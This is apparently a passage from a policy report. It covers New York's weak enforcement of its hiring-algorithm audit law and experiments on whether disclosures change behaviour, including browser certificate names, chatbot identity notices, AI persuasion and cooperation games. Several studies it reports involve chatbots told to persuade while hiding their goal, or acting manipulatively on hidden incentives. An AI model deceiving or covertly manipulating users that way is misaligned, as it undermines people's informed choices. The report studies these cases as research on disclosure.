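The auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring software were misdirected and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for a consulting firm that sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

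The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These findings are strong evidence that the department's reviews were superficial. They are of little use for estimating how many employers ignore the law, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits.

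### The city's reply and what it has done since

Before the audit came out, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

In response to the audit, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, staff training and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it did not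 commit to fully investigating the violations the auditors had flagged.

Those refusals matter more than the improvements it accepted. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers can't get through. Training staff to handle complaints will also achieve little if hardly anyone makes one.

The department has had new leadership since January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but none on hiring software. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an office of AI oversight within the department, with an online portal for complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

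In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, had set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law firm was forecasting stricter enforcement, but it is not yet known whether the department will bring cases under Local Law 144.

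### How the law's design led to these results

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they have good reasons to decide that it doesn't. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500, and only if the city noticed it. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing an audit with a low ratio makes one more likely. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company with bad results to publish nothing. The company could also give the software slightly less weight in its decisions so that the law no longer applies, even though another employer using identical software might still have to publish an audit.

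There is no central register of published audits, so anyone looking for them has to search employers' websites one at a time. Even the department started its review from lists that outsiders had compiled.

Complaints can't make up for this. Applicants often can't tell whether software scored them, and non-compliant employers leave out the notice that would tell them. The department's instructions also ask people who complain for the name and type of the tool. If the hotel never told Maya that it used one, she can't provide either. Applicants can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the department.

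Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The department could at least visit the websites of large employers and ask those with no audit to explain why.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would make violations much easier to identify, but would require audits of software that barely affects who gets hired. It would also remove employers' incentive to rely less on the software, since doing so would no longer exempt them from the law.

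They also recommend a public repository of audits in a standard format. This seems the better place to start because it would cost little and make compliance with the existing duty easier to check. The city could go further and require large employers to declare in the repository if they use no software that the law covers. Those employers could then no longer stay silent, and the city could penalise a false declaration more easily than a missing web page.

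Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers examine their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer's decision to stop using such software for its New York jobs is a small piece of evidence for this. But if that employer went back to human reviewers, no one has to audit them for bias, so the city can't tell whether the employer's applicants are better off.

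## Experiments on whether people use what they are told

Most of New York's disclosures failed before they reached an applicant. Even if the hotel group had published an accurate audit and shown it to Maya, she would still have had to understand it and act on it. Researchers can test whether people understand and act on information by giving it to some and withholding it from others. Website certificates are a useful first example because browsers check one every time they make a secure connection and have tried several ways of showing people the result.

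### What a website's certificate asserts

A certificate is a signed file that links a website's public key to its domain name. A company called a certificate authority signs it after the owner proves that they control the domain. An ordinary certificate for `travel.example` therefore shows that the browser has reached the real `travel.example`. It doesn't show who owns the domain or whether they are honest, so a fraudster can easily get one for a similar address.

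An extended-validation (EV) certificate also names the legal entity behind a website. The certificate authority charges more for it and spends days or weeks on checks. For years, browsers displayed the company's name and country beside the web address. Many proposals for AI agents would similarly show users who is legally behind an agent.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Web's Identity Crisis* that the EV rules don't require the authority to confirm that a company is trustworthy. One researcher legitimately obtained a certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", the name of a well-known payments company, by registering a company by that name in a different US state. Honest names could be confusing too. For example, the personal finance site mint.com displayed the name of its owner, Intuit Inc.

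### The Chrome experiment

Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested whether people used the company name. In January 2019 they hid it from 1 percent of Chrome's users for two weeks and compared them with another 1 percent who still saw it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. If people relied on the name, some of those who no longer saw it should have hesitated to submit a form or enter their card details.

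| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits in which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was larger than chance would explain. People may have clicked on the name out of curiosity or by accident, and they rarely did anything in the panel that opened. Among the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, one had clearly fewer visits per user when the name was missing.

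The experiment imitated an attack in which a fake site copies everything except the company name, so it doesn't show what people would do if the web address also looked wrong. Some users may have protected themselves in ways that Chrome didn't record, such as using a throwaway password.

Surveys of more than 1,800 people in the US and UK had similar results. Some participants saw a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country beside the company's name, such as Russia or Brazil. They were about as comfortable logging in as those who saw the right country, and no more than 8 percent in any group mentioned the country code as odd. In another survey, about 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85 percent said Google. Seven ways of displaying the address made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt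 about logging in. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that people were confident they could tell whose site they were on from its address, but that various disguised addresses fooled them.

Chrome and Firefox both moved the company name into a panel behind the padlock icon. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* dated the releases with this change to September and October 2019. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, said it moved the name because it took up space, could confuse people and did not protect them as intended. It acknowledged that no single study had proved the indicator useless. For Firefox, Hofmann's *Intent to Ship* (2019) also cited duplicate company names, a problem nobody had fixed in 18 months.

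### Warnings and automatic blocking

Browsers do much more when a certificate is invalid. They stop the connection and show a full-page warning, and the user has to do something to continue. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about certificates and encryption, they continued past a third of Firefox's and about 70 percent of Chrome's.

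*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to write a Chrome warning that people would both understand and obey. The team removed the technical terms and gave examples of what an attacker might steal. In 7,537 responses to short surveys, understanding was low for both the new text and the warnings of four existing browsers. But the new design also put the safe choice on a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After Chrome adopted it, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent. So a disclosure can change what people do even if they don't understand it.

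Under the standard in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges et al., 2012), a website can also instruct browsers to end the connection whenever the site's certificate fails a check, with no option for the user to continue. This protects people who would have clicked through a warning, but it can also cut them off from an honest site whose owner has made a mistake.

In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public website without encryption. Previously it only showed the words "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that people can overlook this label, and that it appears only after their data has been exposed. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for unencrypted sites that people visit regularly. In a trial by Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*,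 the median user saw less than one warning a week. From March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will also show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on an authority's key of one type, ECDSA P-256, which hardly any visitor could judge alone.

Software can make these decisions because the checks have definite answers and nearly everyone wants the same response to a failure. The hotel's booking software could similarly reject a request with an invalid signature without asking the manager. Much like the company name in an EV certificate, a valid signature from an unfamiliar travel company is a harder case because it doesn't show whether the guests will turn up.

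The manager could still set a rule once and let the software apply it, such as asking for a deposit from any service whose earlier bookings were often cancelled. If the rule flagged an honest guest by mistake, a deposit would harm them less than a refusal. The manager would decide how much risk to accept, since that depends on the hotel, but would not have to read a disclosure for every booking.

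That approach doesn't work for every decision about AI. Whether to confide in a chatbot about a divorce, or listen to one arguing for a policy, depends on what the person wants from the conversation. For choices like these, it matters whether people use what they are told.

### Telling people that a caller is a machine

An early field experiment found that customers bought much less from a chatbot when it told them what it was. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation,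 purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now, so the result is a poor guide to how disclosure would affect customers today.

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller effect. They worked with YunYou Freight, a large Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, and randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from its voice chatbot. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. The journal's reference number suggests it received the paper in 2022, so these calls also predate current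 voice assistants.

The researchers also had the chatbot use interjections and filler words, as a person might. Drivers then responded more often, talked for longer and were more likely to express interest in the job. Performance improved even when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. A company could give the notice that European law requires and still recover some of the lost responses by making its system sound more human.

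### Persuasion

In two later experiments on political persuasion, a bare notice made no measurable difference. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't name an author to the rest.

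On average, the messages moved people 9.74 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect was probably small. People had noticed the label, since 94.6 percent of those who saw it believed it. Older people, however, were less persuaded by an AI author than by a human one. The word "expert" in the AI label may have made the messages more persuasive, and a legal notice would not normally include it.

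*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, just before the European duty began, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and banner, plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

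The average shift was 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points for people who had read the instructions. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 3.7 points as negligible, and the label's effect was clearly within that range. This is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than a failure to find an effect, which can happen because a sample is too small.

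People learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. In the labelled group, 97.8 percent remembered seeing the label. This is weaker evidence that they noticed it than it seems, because nearly 30 percent of the people who saw no label also remembered seeing one, but the label was hard to miss.

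People who read the instructions did learn something new from them. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, but they did not become noticeably angrier or leave sooner. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and the instructions included an unusually damning order to conceal the goal. If campaigns had to publish their instructions, they would presumably write more innocent ones, and the effect would probably shrink. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

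### Cooperation

Knowing that the other party is an AI can also affect how people treat it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

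A player who always cooperated with a cooperative partner would expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who defected at once, and whose partner then defected for the rest of the game, would expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperation is therefore the better choice, but only if each player trusts the other to keep cooperating.

The experiment had 234 participants. Those playing against GPT-5.2 without conversation cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 percent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 percent. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those chatting with the AI. That difference was borderline statistically significant and faded in the later games.

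Earlier experiments by Dvorak, Engel, von Schenk and their colleagues found instead that cooperation falls when people know they face an AI. Conversation may explain the difference, and so may the behaviour of GPT-5.2, which nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which two people played without talking, so they could not test whether an AI is at a disadvantage when it can't communicate.

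The result also reflects the partner more than the notice, because everyone who played against the AI knew what it was, with no comparison group that believed it was human. The most common strategy was to copy the other player's last move when playing a human, and to cooperate whatever the other player did when playing the AI. That habit could hurt people if the next AI they meet is less cooperative.

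### Richer information and repeated reminders

The chatbot instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment come closest to the information about context that Chan and colleagues would put in an AI ID. DISARM, an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics, gives users another kind of detail. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested it in an experiment with about 480 people. Those who used the interface rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for those who didn't. Afterwards the researchers told both groups what the chatbot's real incentive had been. Those who had used the interface still rated the chatbot's advice lower, so the warning during the conversation had an effect that the later explanation alone did not.

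Disclosure can also change the behaviour of those identified. Jung ran two field experiments, reported in *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, on showing customers the identities of the human staff who handled their complaints. Staff who knew customers could identify them responded faster and more effectively, and customers were more satisfied. But customers also favoured staff from the ethnic majority. An AI agent doesn't have a reputation of its own to worry about as staff do, but its deployer might take more care if complaints named the service. People might also judge an agent by the country or company it came from instead of its record.

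None of these experiments told people a model's name, its score on a safety test or a confidence estimate for its answer. The results for certificates give some reason to doubt that a model's name alone would help, since most people wouldn't know what to conclude from it. A safety score might help more if software turned it into a clear warning, but researchers would need to test that separately.

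Evidence is also hard to find on repeated reminders, such as those California requires companion chatbots to give minors. The experiments described here cover a single conversation or a short session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their disclosure of intent could lose its effect as people get used to it. A reminder might still help someone who has talked to a companion every day for months, though their problem is more likely to be attachment than ignorance. To test this, a study would have to follow people for weeks and measure something like sleep, spending or time with friends.

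### What the experiments leave out

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what people already knew and what the researchers measured. In 2019, many of the customers who answered a sales call presumably took the chatbot for a person, so they learned something from the notice. Nearly everyone in the 2026 persuasion experiment could already tell that they were dealing with AI. Buying something from a caller also differs from changing one's mind about a policy, where the quality of the argument may matter more than its author. A notice might therefore still have a large effect on the telephone, where good synthetic voices are hard to recognize, even if it has none in a chat window.

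The participants also had little at stake. People took the surveys for money, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, someone who learned that a campaign's chatbot was trying to persuade them could close the window. The experiment would not measure that effect, which might be the largest.

These experiments include almost no third parties. The customers and truck drivers answered calls from a company's own system, and the other participants talked or played directly with an AI that the researchers had set up. Nobody had to decide, as the hotel manager does, whether to accept a booking from a stranger's agent. A business can check information against its own records and write rules for its software, so it may make better use of an identifier than a customer would. It may also ignore an identifier for longer if nobody on the staff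 has time to look at it.

### Whether a fall in trust is a harm

Luo and colleagues attributed the lost sales to a bias against objectively competent machines. But their evidence of competence was mostly the chatbot's high sales, which don't show that it gave customers good advice. Some customers who hung up may have missed a product they would have liked, and others may have avoided one they didn't need. Customers who prefer not to buy from a machine also used the notice as lawmakers intended.

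Participants' loss of trust in the chatbot is easier to justify in the *DISARM* experiment, because the chatbot was manipulative. Their trust in AI generally also fell, whether or not they had used the interface. The researchers attribute this to exposure to a manipulative agent, but they measured trust in AI after telling all participants about the chatbot's incentive, which may have caused some of the fall.

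Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is more ambiguous. The disclosure made a chatbot that hid its purpose less persuasive, but the chatbot was instructed to use facts, and some of the arguments people resisted may have been good. Such a disclosure might also make a health authority less persuasive if it openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination.

Disclosure should therefore be judged by whether people lose more trust in bad systems than in good ones, not by how far trust falls. Suppose the hotel receives 100 booking requests from AI agents, ten of them fake. The table uses invented figures to compare a general notice with a record of which services have sent fake bookings before.

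| What the manager learns | Genuine bookings accepted | Fake bookings accepted | Share of accepted bookings that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| That an AI sent each request, so she turns away half at random | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Which services have a record of fake bookings | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |

The notice lowers her trust much more but makes her no better at picking out the fakes. It would help her only if AI agents sent fake bookings more often than people did, and even then it would penalise every honest agent. With the record, she turns away just 13 requests, including most of the fakes.

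To measure whether a disclosure helps people tell honest systems from dishonest ones, researchers would have to give participants a mixture of both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same persuasive chatbot for everyone, and both groups in the *DISARM* experiment dealt with a manipulative one. Those designs can show that a disclosure makes people more wary, but not whether they would be just as wary of a system that deserved their trust.
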